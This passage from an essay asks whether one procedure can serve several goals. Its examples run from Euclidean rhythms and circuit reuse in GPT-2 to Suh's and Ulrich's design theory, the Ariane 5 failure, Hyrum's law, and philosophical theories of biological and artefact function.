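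| Groups | How many of each | Euclid's step |
|---|---|---|
| x, x, x and o, o, o, o, o | 3 and 5 | 5 = 1 × 3 + 2 |
| xo, xo, xo and o, o | 3 and 2 | 3 = 1 × 2 + 1 |
| xoo, xoo and xo | 2 and 1 | she stops |

Only one odd group is left, so she has nothing more to spread out. Putting the groups in a row gives xooxooxo, with gaps of 3, 3 and 2 pulses between beats. This is the *tresillo*, a common rhythm in Cuban music.

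The numbers in the middle column shrink just as they do in Euclid's procedure. Someone who wanted the greatest common divisor of 3 and 5 would do one more division, 2 = 2 × 1 + 0, and report the 1. In the rhythm, the greatest common divisor is the number of times the pattern occurs in the bar. For the tresillo it is 1, so the pattern doesn't repeat. With 4 beats in 12 pulses, there are 8 silent pulses, and the greatest common divisor of 4 and 8 is 4, so the drummer plays xoo four times.

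The blog post *euclidean rhythms* credits the link with Euclid to Godfried Toussaint, a computer scientist who also studied music and who published it in 2005. In 2003, Bjorklund had worked out an equivalent procedure for the Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator in Tennessee that produces neutrons. He needed its timing system to spread a given number of pulses as evenly as possible over a given number of machine cycles. The tresillo rhythm is a solution for 3 pulses in 8 cycles.

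*The Distance Geometry of Music* (2007) proves that these patterns are the most even, as measured by placing the beats on a circle and adding up the straight-line distances between every pair. On a circle of radius 1, gaps of 3, 3 and 2 give a total of 5.11, gaps of 4, 2 and 2 give 4.83, and three beats in a row give 2.94. No other pattern reaches 5.11, apart from the same one started at a different point. The results also apply to scales. Seven notes spread as evenly as possible over the 12 keys of an octave have the same spacing as the white keys on a piano.

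The drummer and the accelerator engineer can thus use the same procedure, unmodified, for unrelated goals. Finding a greatest common divisor is less closely related. Somebody reducing a fraction goes through the same numbers but builds no pattern, while the drummer keeps the pattern and doesn't need the final number. Whether these are one procedure or two depends on whether building the pattern counts as part of the procedure.

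### One procedure or two?

One could object that the drummer and the engineer do not share a procedure, because procedures with different goals are different procedures. On this view, they carry out two operations with a common part, as do the chess player and the historian.

Rapaport distinguishes two ways of stating an algorithm, "Do P" and "To accomplish goal G, do P". The chess program and the war simulation are one algorithm under the shorter form and two under the longer. Robin Hill, a former student of his, favours the longer form because someone considering using an algorithm needs some idea of the task as well as the instructions.

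Leaving the goal out of a procedure's definition makes it harder to say when something has gone wrong. In Carol Cleland's example, a recipe for hollandaise sauce tells the cook to mix eggs and oil. Suppose that the mixture turns into sauce on Earth but stays a mess on the Moon. If the procedure is just the mixing, a cook on the Moon has carried it out perfectly. To say that it failed, we need something besides the steps, such as a specification or the cook's goal. Likewise, someone who wants to buy a chess program needs to know more than its steps. These difficulties seem bearable, because people can judge a procedure against a specification without making the specification part of the procedure.

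Counting the goal as part of a procedure has odder results. The teacher who sorts papers on Monday to copy marks and on Friday to find gaps would be using two procedures, although she follows the same instructions both days. If she changed her goal halfway through a pile, she would switch procedures without doing anything differently. Nobody could find another use for an existing procedure either, because changing the goal would make it a different procedure.

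The objection would also make it impossible for one operation to serve two different goals, whatever anyone discovered about sorting or rhythms. But it grants that the two operations have a common part, and if that part is a series of steps, it is an operation too. This shared operation serves both goals, so the one-to-many relation still holds for it. A defender of the objection could reply that nobody carries out the common part without some goal. That may be true, but the common part can still be the same operation when the goals differ.

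Rapaport leaves the choice open, though he argues that an algorithm does not need a purpose to be an algorithm. He contrasts Cleland's view, on which the chess and war programs differ, with that of Gualtiero Piccinini, who identifies a computing mechanism by its instructions and not by how people interpret its symbols. For Piccinini, the mechanism is a single machine however many interpretations it has. With n interpretations, there are n + 1 correct descriptions of what it does, one for each interpretation and one for the bare manipulation of symbols. The program that plays both noughts and crosses and the number game has two interpretations, so it has three correct descriptions.

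Rapaport also connects these examples with multiple realisation. If "Do P" is the abstract description, winning a chess game and winning a battle are two ways of realising it. He lets the steps and the goal vary independently, which makes the many-to-many relation easy to state.

### Shared parts in language models

In the examples so far, people chose to reuse a procedure or noticed that they could. A language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, learns its procedures in training, so researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it reuses any. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

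An early study of reuse is Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They examined GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. Its *attention heads* are units that weight the words in a text and pass on information from them. Merullo and colleagues wanted to know whether the model used the same heads for two tasks:

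- *Indirect objects.* Matthew and Robert had fun at school, and Robert gave a ring to somebody. The model has to continue with "Matthew". It preferred the right name every time.
- *Coloured objects.* A text lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

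To find the heads that mattered, the researchers ran the model on two slightly different texts, copied a head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then worked backwards to find the heads that influenced these. The set of parts that produces a behaviour is called a *circuit*.

The two circuits are similar. In both tasks, some heads detect a repetition, such as the second "Robert" or the second "pencil", and *mover heads* near the end copy a word into the answer. The circuits differ in the heads between these two steps. For indirect objects, *inhibition heads* steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, so they copy the other one. For coloured objects, other heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the mover heads towards its colour.

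Of the 32 heads that mattered most in at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) mattered most in both. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two. Some pairs of tasks overlap far less. In a smaller GPT-2 model, the circuit that other researchers had found for judging whether one number is greater than another shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit. Still, the 78% figure depends on the researchers' decision to count only the top 2% of heads at each stage, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

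In their second experiment, Merullo and colleagues tested whether the shared parts also work together in the same way. In the coloured-objects task, the inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their signal over all the colours. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a *negative mover head*, which makes whatever word it attends to less likely.

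| Heads that the researchers changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The changes caused no new mistakes. The rise in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers already knew which colours were wrong and gave the model that information. A head that makes words less likely should help when someone points it at wrong answers. Changing the inhibition heads was more informative, because the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object task. This suggests that the inhibition and mover heads form a unit that can serve either task.

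The goals here belong to the people who want the right name or the right colour. The experiment does not depend on whether GPT-2 has any goals.

Later evidence on how far such reuse extends is mixed. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues varied the wording of the indirect-object task in 2024 and found that the model reused the circuit but added connections from its input. In 2026, de Varda and colleagues studied whether the overlap between circuits predicts how accurately models do arithmetic in numbers and in words. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* warns against assuming that a model will or won't reuse a circuit in a new setting.

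Its own experiment selected heads using problems written in symbols and tested them on problems in ordinary language. The heads had an effect there too, which supports partial reuse. But both kinds of problem required a yes or no answer, so the heads might have helped with producing the answer rather than weighing the evidence. GPT-2's two tasks raise a similar doubt. Merullo and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected both to need similar steps. Both end with the model copying one word from a short list, such as "Matthew" or "blue", so under a general enough description they are the same task.

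## Shared and duplicated parts in engineered systems

The designers of a machine decide in advance which parts will do which jobs, whereas Merullo and colleagues had to look inside GPT-2 to find out which heads it used for both tasks. Some designers record these decisions in a grid, like the table of Euclid's steps and people's goals, and use it to work out the drawbacks of giving one part two jobs.

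### The design matrix

Nam Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, starts with two lists. *Functional requirements* are the smallest set of independent requirements that a product has to meet, so together they make up a specification. *Design parameters* are the features that the designer sets in order to meet them, such as the thickness of a wall or the speed of a fan. A *design matrix* connects the lists, with a row for each requirement and a column for each parameter. With two requirements and two parameters, it stands for two equations:

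- FR1 = A11 × DP1 + A12 × DP2
- FR2 = A21 × DP1 + A22 × DP2

Each A measures how strongly a parameter affects a requirement, and 0 means no effect. If DP1 affects only FR1 and DP2 affects only FR2, then A12 and A21 are both 0, and Suh calls the design *uncoupled*. If only one is 0, the design is *decoupled*. If neither is 0, it is *coupled*.

Van Eikema Hommes (2010) uses a common teaching example, the water tap, in an MIT lecture. Suppose a basin's hot tap gives water at 60 degrees and its cold tap gives water at 10 degrees. Somebody washing their hands wants a certain flow and temperature. If h and c are the litres per minute from the hot and cold taps, the flow is h + c and the temperature is (60h + 10c)/(h + c).

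| Hot tap (litres a minute) | Cold tap (litres a minute) | Total flow | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 35° |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 38.6° |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 31.4° |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 35° |

Opening either tap changes both results, so the basin is a coupled design. To get more water at the same temperature, the person has to adjust both taps. Starting from 3 litres of each, the effects of one extra litre are:

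| | One more litre of hot | One more litre of cold |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | +1 | +1 |
| Temperature | +3.6° | −3.6° |

The minus sign shows that an operation harms a goal. The table for Euclid's steps had no such entry. For a person who wants more water and warmer water, opening the cold tap helps by increasing the flow but harms by lowering the temperature. The numbers also depend on the starting point. From 4 litres of hot and 3 of cold, another litre of hot raises the temperature by only 2.7 degrees.

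A single-lever mixer has a separate movement for each result. Lifting the lever sets the flow, and turning it sets the proportion of hot water. If the proportion is s, the temperature is 10 + 50s degrees, whatever the flow. At 6 litres a minute, turning the lever from s = 0.5 to s = 0.6 raises the temperature from 35 to 40 degrees and leaves the flow unchanged. Inside the valve, the hot flow rises from 3 litres a minute to 3.6 and the cold flow falls from 3 to 2.4. Somebody with two taps could get the same result, but would have to find both settings by trial and error.

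An electric shower with one knob for the flow and another for the heater's power is a decoupled design. The flow knob changes both the flow and the temperature, while the power knob changes only the temperature. For example, if the water arrives at 10 degrees, about 7 kilowatts will heat 4 litres a minute to 35 degrees, but 5 litres a minute to only 30. A person who sets the flow first and the power second needs to set each knob only once. In the other order, setting the flow changes the temperature, so the power has to be set again.

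Suh's Independence Axiom requires designers to keep functional requirements independent. It allows uncoupled designs, allows decoupled ones if people adjust the parameters in the right order, and rules out coupled ones. One of his examples is Newcomen's eighteenth-century steam engine, which pumped water out of mines. Steam pushed a piston out of a cylinder, and cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a vacuum that pulled the piston back. The same cylinder had to be hot for the first step and cold for the next, and reheating it wasted steam and time. In 1769 James Watt added a separate condenser so the cylinder could stay hot.

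Suh's other example is the refrigerator. Many refrigerators use one fan for both the freezer and the chilled section, so the temperature of the chilled section depends on what the freezer needs. Engineers who gave the chilled section its own fan found that 100 grams of water cooled from 25 to 10 degrees in 37 minutes, compared with 58 in a conventional model. Some of the gain may come from blowing more air over the water, but the temperature also varied less, as one would expect from separate control.

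These cases suggest that independence is a good rule of thumb, but Suh makes a stronger claim. He calls it an axiom, meaning a truth without counterexamples, and says he found it by looking for what good designs have in common. But a coupled design can still work. People have washed their hands at two-tap basins for generations, and the mixer mainly saves them from adjusting both taps.

### Modular and integral products

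A single part can meet several independent requirements. Suh gives the example of an aluminium drinks can, which has to hold pressure, survive a fall, stack, open easily and use little metal, among other things. An expert at a can manufacturer counted 12 requirements, and an engineer who had improved the can told Suh that they were independent. Yet the can has only three pieces: the body, the lid and the opening tab. Most of the design parameters are details of the shape, such as the curve of the base or the narrowing at the top.

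Karl Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, calls a product's architecture *modular* if each part does one job and changing a part does not force a change in its neighbours. He calls it *integral* if a part does several jobs, a job is spread over several parts, or neighbouring parts have to change together.

He compares two designs for a trailer. In the modular design, a box protects the cargo from the weather, a bed supports it, springs suspend it, a hitch connects the trailer to the car, and a fairing reduces air drag. In the integral design, the body has slots cut into its upper and lower halves. The strips of material between the slots act as springs, so the shell both protects and suspends the cargo.

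If the manufacturer offers two kinds of hitch, trailers with and without reduced drag, and three choices each for weather protection, load and ride, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 different trailers. Ulrich says that the modular design needs 12 types of part, though his list adds up to 13: one fairing, two hitches, three boxes, three beds, three sets of springs and one set of wheels. The integral design needs 73. Its nosepiece alone comes in 12 versions, one for each combination of hitch, drag and load, because it helps with all three. The difference matters less to a factory with computer-controlled cutters, which can make a different nosepiece each time at little extra cost.

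Whether a job has one part or several also depends on how finely one divides the product. If every screw counts as a part, every job in the modular trailer involves many parts. Ulrich solves this by imagining the product in pieces, down to the last washer, and asking whether the pieces can be grouped so that each group does one job. The modular trailer passes this test, but the integral one fails because no grouping can separate the spring from the shell when both are the same sheet of material. The result still depends on how finely one divides the jobs, since a trailer with the single job "carry more cargo" would pass however it was built.

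Suh and Ulrich both accept some integral designs, though Ulrich names Suh among the scholars who treat modular design as ideal. Ulrich objects to that view because he thinks no architecture is best in every case. Suh approves of the can, which is integral by Ulrich's definition because its three pieces do 12 jobs. He also advises designers to combine features in a single part when those features can still meet the requirements independently. He and Ulrich disagree about designs in which combining the parts also couples the requirements. Suh would reject them, while Ulrich would accept some of them to reduce weight or cost.

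### What sharing saves

Ulrich and Seering had earlier described in detail what they called *function sharing*, in which a single part does several jobs. In Ulrich's example, a conventional motorcycle has a steel frame that holds the engine and gearbox. Some high-performance motorcycles save weight by omitting the separate frame, because the cast aluminium casing around the engine and gearbox is already strong enough to hold the machine together.

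This is a difficult case for one of Suh's theorems, which states that an existing design cannot meet its set of requirements once a new one is added. The casing could meet a new requirement because its designers had unintentionally made it strong enough already.

Chakrabarti (2001), in *Sharing in Design*, calls "function sharing" a misnomer, since the jobs share a part and not the other way round. He prefers "structure sharing" and keeps "function sharing" for several parts that do one job together. He also separates sharing at the same time from sharing by turns, which gives four patterns:

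| | At the same time | One or the other |
|---|---|---|
| One part, several jobs | A cable holds up a lamp and supplies its current | A sofa bed is a sofa or a bed |
| Several parts, one job | Four legs hold up a table | A radio runs on mains power or a battery |

The difference in the top row is like the one between a teacher who sorts one pile for two reasons and a teacher who sorts on Monday for one reason and on Friday for another.

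Using one part for several functions reduces the number of parts, which saves weight, space and assembly work, but separate parts make a product easier to change, repair and diagnose. For example, when a lamp hangs from a chain, an electrician can replace its wire without touching the chain, but if the wire also holds up the lamp, she has to support the lamp some other way while she works. Chakrabarti ranks the one-part patterns as the most economical and the several-part patterns as the easiest to change. He bases this ranking on reasoning and a review of products, and his measures are only a first attempt.

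Chakrabarti compares two miniature lamps, each of which has to produce light, keep it steady and let it out through the glass. One lamp has four parts, including a metal base. The other has three, because the coil that glows also holds the lamp together. To measure coupling, he counts the links between parts and functions and divides by the number of possible links. The lamp with a base has 7 of 12 (58%), and the lamp without one has 6 of 9 (67%). The design without a base therefore uses one fewer part but is slightly more coupled. A different decision about one indirect link could close the gap.

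In Ulrich's account, the trade-off between modular and integral designs depends on what the customer cares about. The brightness of a trailer's tail light depends only on the lamp, so a specialist can improve the lamp without considering the rest of the trailer. The trailer's weight depends on every part, and designers can reduce it substantially only by making single parts serve several functions or by packing parts closely together. When a modular product fails a test, engineers usually have to change only one or two parts, whereas changing the performance of an integral product is likely to require adjusting many parts together.

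Combining jobs in one part can also create problems that neither job had alone. Carmakers usually carry electricity through separate cables, but they could build the conductors into doors or body panels. *Design principles and multilevel structures for multifunctional and multimaterial design* (2022) points out that the conductors must not weaken the panel and must keep working while it bends under load.

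### Spares that fail together

Suh calls a design redundant if it has more design parameters than requirements. For example, a basin with two hot taps and one cold one could give 6 litres at 35 degrees in many ways, because the two hot taps can supply the 3 litres of hot water in any proportion. Suh advises the designer to fix the extra parameter, for instance by leaving one hot tap shut. An engineer worried about failure would see the shut tap as a spare.

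A spare helps less the more often it fails at the same time as the original. Suppose a unit fails on one flight in 1,000, and a rocket carries two. If the failures are unrelated, both units fail on one flight in a million. But if one failure in ten comes from a cause that stops both units, such as a mistake in their shared design, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often. If every failure comes from a shared cause, the spare doesn't help.

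*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, describes how the European rocket Ariane 5 lost two units in this way on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its movement and orientation. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The two had identical hardware and software.

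Much of the software came from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the measuring instruments before launch. It worked out which way was down and which way was north, assuming the rocket was standing still. On earlier models, the engineers had kept the routine running for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode. This let them restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989.

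Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The team kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they did not want to change something that worked. The routine therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless.

One of those results was a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format with a maximum value of 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number always stayed small enough to fit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large.

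| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units switch to flight mode |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |

As the active unit shut down, it sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off its boosters, which triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

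The duplicated units were, in Lions's words, "still healthy". Each had followed its specification, which required it to stop its processor after any error. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is unlikely to have the same fault at the same moment, but not for a mistake in software that both units run.

Sharing also contributed to the failure. The alignment routine was useless in flight, but it ran on the same processor as the calculations that the rocket needed, so an error in the routine stopped those calculations too. Engineers had found seven numbers that could cause this kind of error and had protected only four of them, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they thought those numbers could not grow too large.

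A standby unit with differently written software would have been degenerate, in the biologists' sense, rather than a duplicate, and might have survived. But programmers working from the same specification can share a mistaken assumption, and the specification for these units did not include Ariane 5's flight path. The board instead recommended changes that would have helped even with identical units, such as switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, letting a unit keep sending its best estimates after an error, and testing the real equipment in simulated flights. In the simulations before the launch, engineers had replaced the units with a software model. When investigators later ran the actual software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way.

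### Hyrum's law

The alignment routine kept running after it had lost its use, but a routine can also gain uses that its designer never chose. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, noticed this while changing code that many other programs relied on. He observed that once an interface, the part of a program that other programs use, has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. Programmers call this *Hyrum's law*.

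For example, suppose an accountant sorts her invoices by date and then by supplier, and needs the second sort to keep each supplier's invoices in date order. Her software's sorting routine happens to do this, although it is documented only as sorting. After the first sort, her invoices are Baker, 3 March; Adams, 5 March; Baker, 9 March. After the second, they are Adams, 5 March; Baker, 3 March; Baker, 9 March.

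The makers then replace the routine with a faster one, which puts Baker's invoice of 9 March before the one of 3 March. The list is still sorted by supplier, so the new routine meets its specification, but the accountant's report is wrong. The two routines differ even by the coarsest standard for comparing procedures, because they give different outputs for the same input. The makers missed the difference because their specification allows both outputs.

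A design matrix would not have helped them, because it has rows only for the requirements that the designers chose, and the accountant added her requirement without telling anybody. Whether preserving the order has become part of the routine's purpose depends on one's theory of purpose, but changing the order does the same damage either way.

Developers of programming languages have differed in how they treat side effects that programmers might come to rely on. Python's dictionaries store values under names. In 2016 a change that saved memory also made dictionaries keep their entries in the order in which a program added them. Python's developers at first called this a detail that programmers should not rely on, then guaranteed it in the next version. Go's developers deliberately vary the order in which a program goes through the entries of a similar collection, so that programmers discover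 early that they cannot depend on it.

Hyrum's law partly justifies the Ariane team's caution. Removing an old routine may break something that nobody knew depended on it, so leaving working software alone can seem safer. But keeping this routine also meant running it during a kind of flight it had never been used in before. Simulating the whole flight, once with the routine on and once with it off, could have exposed the overflow and shown whether anything else on the rocket still relied on the routine.

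## What gives an operation its purpose

The accountant's sorting routine served one of her goals by keeping her invoices in date order, but it is less clear whether that was part of the routine's purpose. Having a purpose is different from serving a goal, because a thing can fail to achieve its purpose. A heart with a leaking valve is still for pumping blood, which is why a doctor would call it defective. A thing can also do something useful that is not its purpose. The heart makes a sound that helps doctors diagnose disease, but few people would say that hearts are for making sounds.

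Philosophers usually call a purpose a "function", in a sense unrelated to input-output functions. Tugby holds in *Teleology* that an adequate theory should distinguish purposes from accidental benefits, and things that malfunction from things that have no purpose. Four common theories trace a thing's purpose to, respectively, someone's intention, a history of selection, the thing's contribution to a larger system, and the usefulness of describing it as having that purpose.

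### Makers and users

The obvious view is that tools and programs get their purposes from people's intentions. On a maker-based version, F is a purpose of x if somebody made x, or put it where it is, because they believed it would do F. On a user-based version, F is a purpose of x if somebody regularly uses x to do F.

The maker and the user can have different plans, and sometimes there is only a user. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagines a piece of stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic. Its shadow moves across the mosaic, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Nobody made this sundial, but Cummins accepts that its purpose is to tell the time. He also accepts that a block of wood has the purpose of being a doorstop if somebody regularly uses it as one.

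Intention also explains how a device can have a purpose it fails to serve. If an engineer fits a device to prevent accidents, that is its purpose even if it turns out to be useless. But hearts and brains have no maker or regular user, so on this theory they have no purpose. Cummins sets intentions aside in scientific work for this reason. He adds that intentions can mislead even where there is a designer, as with a complex computer, because what the designer intended may differ from what the machine does.

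### A history of success

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is a purpose of X if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Removing waste from the blood is a function of the kidneys because it meets two conditions. Animals have kidneys because kidneys remove waste, and the removal of waste results from having kidneys. The sound of the heart fails the first condition, since thumping is not why animals have hearts. The formula also covers deliberate choice, since a person may keep a knife in the kitchen because it cuts.

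A kidney starts to form before it has removed any waste, so its own work cannot explain why it is there. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a definition that looks to a thing's predecessors instead. Roughly, F is a purpose of x, or in her terms a *proper function*, if x meets one of these conditions:

- x is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F, partly because of features that x shares with them, and x exists because they did F.
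- Something whose own purpose is to do F produced x, and it normally does F by producing things like x.

The second condition covers new things, such as a skin pattern that no cuttlefish has had before. The pattern's purpose is still to hide the animal, because that is the purpose of the mechanism that produced it.

Millikan argues that a thing's purpose comes from its history, mainly because some things cannot do what they are for. A deformed heart that has never pumped is still a copy of hearts that did, so it still has the purpose of pumping. A theory based only on what the heart can do now has trouble explaining why it is defective rather than a different kind of object. Millikan offers her account as a theoretical definition, not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean, so conflicts with everyday intuition count less against it.

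Using history to determine purpose also has difficulties. Cave fish have the remnants of eyes, which selection once favoured for sight. It is doubtful that seeing is still the purpose of these remnants after so many generations in the dark.

Cummins objected in 1975 to the idea that a part's purpose explains why an organism has it. Freshwater protozoans have a small sac, the contractile vacuole, that expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is too little water. The vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so its job in fresh water cannot be that reason. In his account, an organism has a part because its genes specify it. He held that the mutations that change genes do not depend on what would be useful, and that natural selection only removes the genetic plans that fail.

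Cummins grants that selection may help explain why a certain sort of organism exists. A defender of the historical theory could reply that this is enough. Animals with hearts exist today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, even if no ancestor acquired a heart in order to pump blood.

The theory need not be limited to living things either. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, which is mainly about meaning, traces the purposes in a language model back to the training algorithm that optimised the model, the people who optimised the algorithm, and the evolution that optimised the people. But according to the post, the theory doesn't need to mention evolution. On this broader view, any process that shapes a thing for a result can give it a purpose.

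### A part in a larger system

Cummins wants purposes to explain what a system can do, not why its parts are there. In his definition, the purpose of x in a system s is to do F, relative to an analysis of one of the system's capacities, if:

- x is capable of doing F in s, and
- the analysis correctly explains the system's capacity, partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F.

For example, the circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body, and part of the explanation is that the heart can pump. The heart is therefore a pump relative to that explanation.

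Cummins gives a matching definition for activities that suits operations better. A cook may stir a mixture to stop it sticking to the pot, but stirring has different purposes in other recipes, and even at different points in one recipe. Similarly, on an assembly line that makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product and be the worker's whole job for another. When there are several capacities to explain, one operation can have several purposes, and none of them is more genuine than the rest.

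Critics object that this definition assigns purposes too easily. The structure of a nose explains how a face can support a pair of glasses, but supporting glasses does not seem to be what noses are for. Cummins himself raises a similar problem. Every part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and these combine into the noise of the whole system. The heart's ability to beat at different speeds explains why that noise can vary in tempo, so the definition seems to make noise-making a purpose of the heart.

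His answer is that some explanations of this kind are worth much more than others. An analysis is more interesting when:

- the abilities of the parts are simpler than those of the system,
- the abilities of the parts are different in kind from those of the system, and
- the parts have to work together in a complicated way.

The analysis of the noise does badly on all of these criteria, since it explains a noisy whole by its noisy parts. An explanation of how a computer solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros does well. Cummins admits that this leaves no sharp line, so whether a part has a purpose is a matter of degree.

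Malfunction is a bigger problem for the definition. It requires that x be capable of doing F, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the purpose of pumping. If we give it that purpose because other members of its kind pump, the purpose no longer comes from what this heart contributes. Partly for this reason, some philosophers use both theories. Millikan writes in a later essay that her proper functions overlap with the functions Cummins describes, and that both notions are legitimate. Godfrey-Smith also resists merging the theories.

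Tugby prefers a theory that limits which capacities count. On this theory, a part has a purpose when it contributes to a *goal* of the system, as the metal strip in a thermostat does by gauging the temperature. The sound of the heart would then have no purpose unless it helped the animal reach one of its goals. The theory also needs an account of how a thermostat or a plant can have a goal, which Tugby recognises is the harder part.

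### The most useful description

Daniel Dennett denied that there is any deep fact about purposes for the other theories to describe. In his view, it is apt to describe a thing as being for F if that description yields better predictions than other descriptions do. In Wentworth, Kumar and Petersen (2024), *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, the philosopher Steve Petersen uses the first wings as an example. They may have first helped animals balance, or done something else, and later helped them glide. There was no exact moment when gliding became their purpose. But at some stage, an observer who thought of them as gliding aids would have predicted the animals' behaviour better than one who thought of them as balance aids.

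Under Dennett's theory, a thing can have several purposes if several descriptions of its purpose predict its behavior equally well, or if different observers want to predict different things about it. It has no purpose if assuming one doesn't help anyone predict what it does, as with a pebble moving on a beach.

### Four hard cases

The theories differ on four cases. In the first, a woman buys a hammer and only uses it to hold a door open. In the second, which is Dennett's, a company builds a drinks machine in the United States to accept quarters, and somebody moves it to Panama, where it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin it cannot distinguish from a quarter. In the third, a frog that lives on flies also snaps at small pellets. In the fourth, an animal forms in a swamp by an extremely unlikely accident. Its heart matches an ordinary one molecule for molecule, but the animal has no ancestors.

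| | Intention | Selection | Contribution | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Driving nails for its maker, holding the door for its owner | Driving nails, and arguably holding the door | Depends on the system | Depends on the question |
| Drinks machine | Taking quarters for its maker, quarter-balboas for its new owner | Quarters, and quarter-balboas if somebody chose it for them | Quarters in one country, quarter-balboas in the other | The same, with no exact moment of change |
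| Frog's snap | None | Catching food, or catching flies | Depends on the capacity | Several descriptions fit |
| Chance heart | None | None | Pumping, among others | Pumping |
| Number of purposes | Several, one or none | Often one, sometimes several or none | As many as there are good analyses | One, several or none |

The hammer shows an ambiguity in Wright's word "there". The hammer exists because hammers drive nails, but it is beside the door because it holds the door open. For Cummins, the hammer's purpose depends on which system we consider. It is for holding the door open relative to the house's ability to let in air, and could be for driving nails relative to the owner's ability to put up shelves. Petersen thinks most philosophers would be untroubled by this and would say that a hammer's purpose depends on people's intentions, but would be less willing to say the same about a heart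 or an eye.

The drinks machine enters the same internal state when it accepts a quarter as when it accepts a quarter-balboa. Accepting the quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, and accepting the quarter is a mistake in Panama, although the mechanism is the same in both countries. Inspecting the mechanism would therefore not show which coin the machine was meant to accept.

On the selection theory, whether the machine has a new purpose depends on how it got to Panama. If a drinks company picked it because it takes quarter-balboas, it has a new purpose, because taking them is why it is there. If somebody shipped it by mistake and never noticed, it has no new purpose. Dennett saw no need for a precise answer about when the purpose changes. He used the example to argue that human thoughts also get their meaning from circumstances.

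The frog is a hard case for the selection theory if almost every small dark thing that moved past its ancestors was a fly, because an ancestor that caught flies then also caught small dark moving things. That makes it hard to tell from selection whether a frog that snaps at a pellet and catches it has made a mistake, because the snap is for catching flies, or has succeeded, because the snap is for catching small dark moving things. A defender of the theory can reply that the food in the flies kept the ancestors alive and their colour did not. This favours catching food over catching small dark things, but it does not separate catching food from catching flies, because the ancestors did both each time.

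The contribution theory handles the pellet differently. Snapping helps the frog feed itself when it catches a fly but not when it catches a pellet, though a pellet is as good as a fly if the capacity being explained is hitting small moving targets. On this theory, the frog's snap at a pellet isn't an error, and what it contributes depends on which capacity someone wants to explain.

The theories disagree most about the heart that formed by chance. It pumps as well as any other heart, but it has no history, so by Millikan's definition it has no purpose. Some philosophers accept this, but Ramana Kumar, an AI alignment researcher and one of the three speakers in the dialogue, thinks it is a mistake. He says that evolution explains how something as improbable as a heart came to exist, but he wants to know which feature of a heart makes it *for* pumping, and a heart with no history would have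 that feature too.

A reader who commented on the dialogue doubted that a theory has to cover such improbable cases, but also disliked tracing every purpose to biological evolution, since nobody has proved that all agency must come from it. A better reason to take the chance heart seriously is that it separates a heart's past from its present, which always go together in ordinary hearts.

*Teleology and Function*, a set of lecture slides, describes a theory in which a heart that arose by chance has a purpose and can still malfunction. Living things die unless they constantly repair and maintain themselves, so on this theory a part's purpose is whatever it does to keep the organism going. A heart that stops pumping is therefore malfunctioning, whether or not it has ancestors. However, the theory needs a way to decide what counts as the organism. A cancer cell maintains itself very well while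 harming the person, and it is unclear whether a bee's parts are for maintaining the bee or the colony.

### Driftwood and compression

The third speaker in the dialogue, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, proposed a way to make the descriptive theory more exact. Computer scientists can measure how complicated a thing is by the length of the shortest program that generates a description of it. Wentworth observed that sometimes the shortest program has this form:

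- Find the x with the highest objective(x), among those that satisfy constraints(x).

If a program of this form is much shorter than any program of another form, one can model the thing well as the result of optimising for that objective. The objective is then a good candidate for its purpose.

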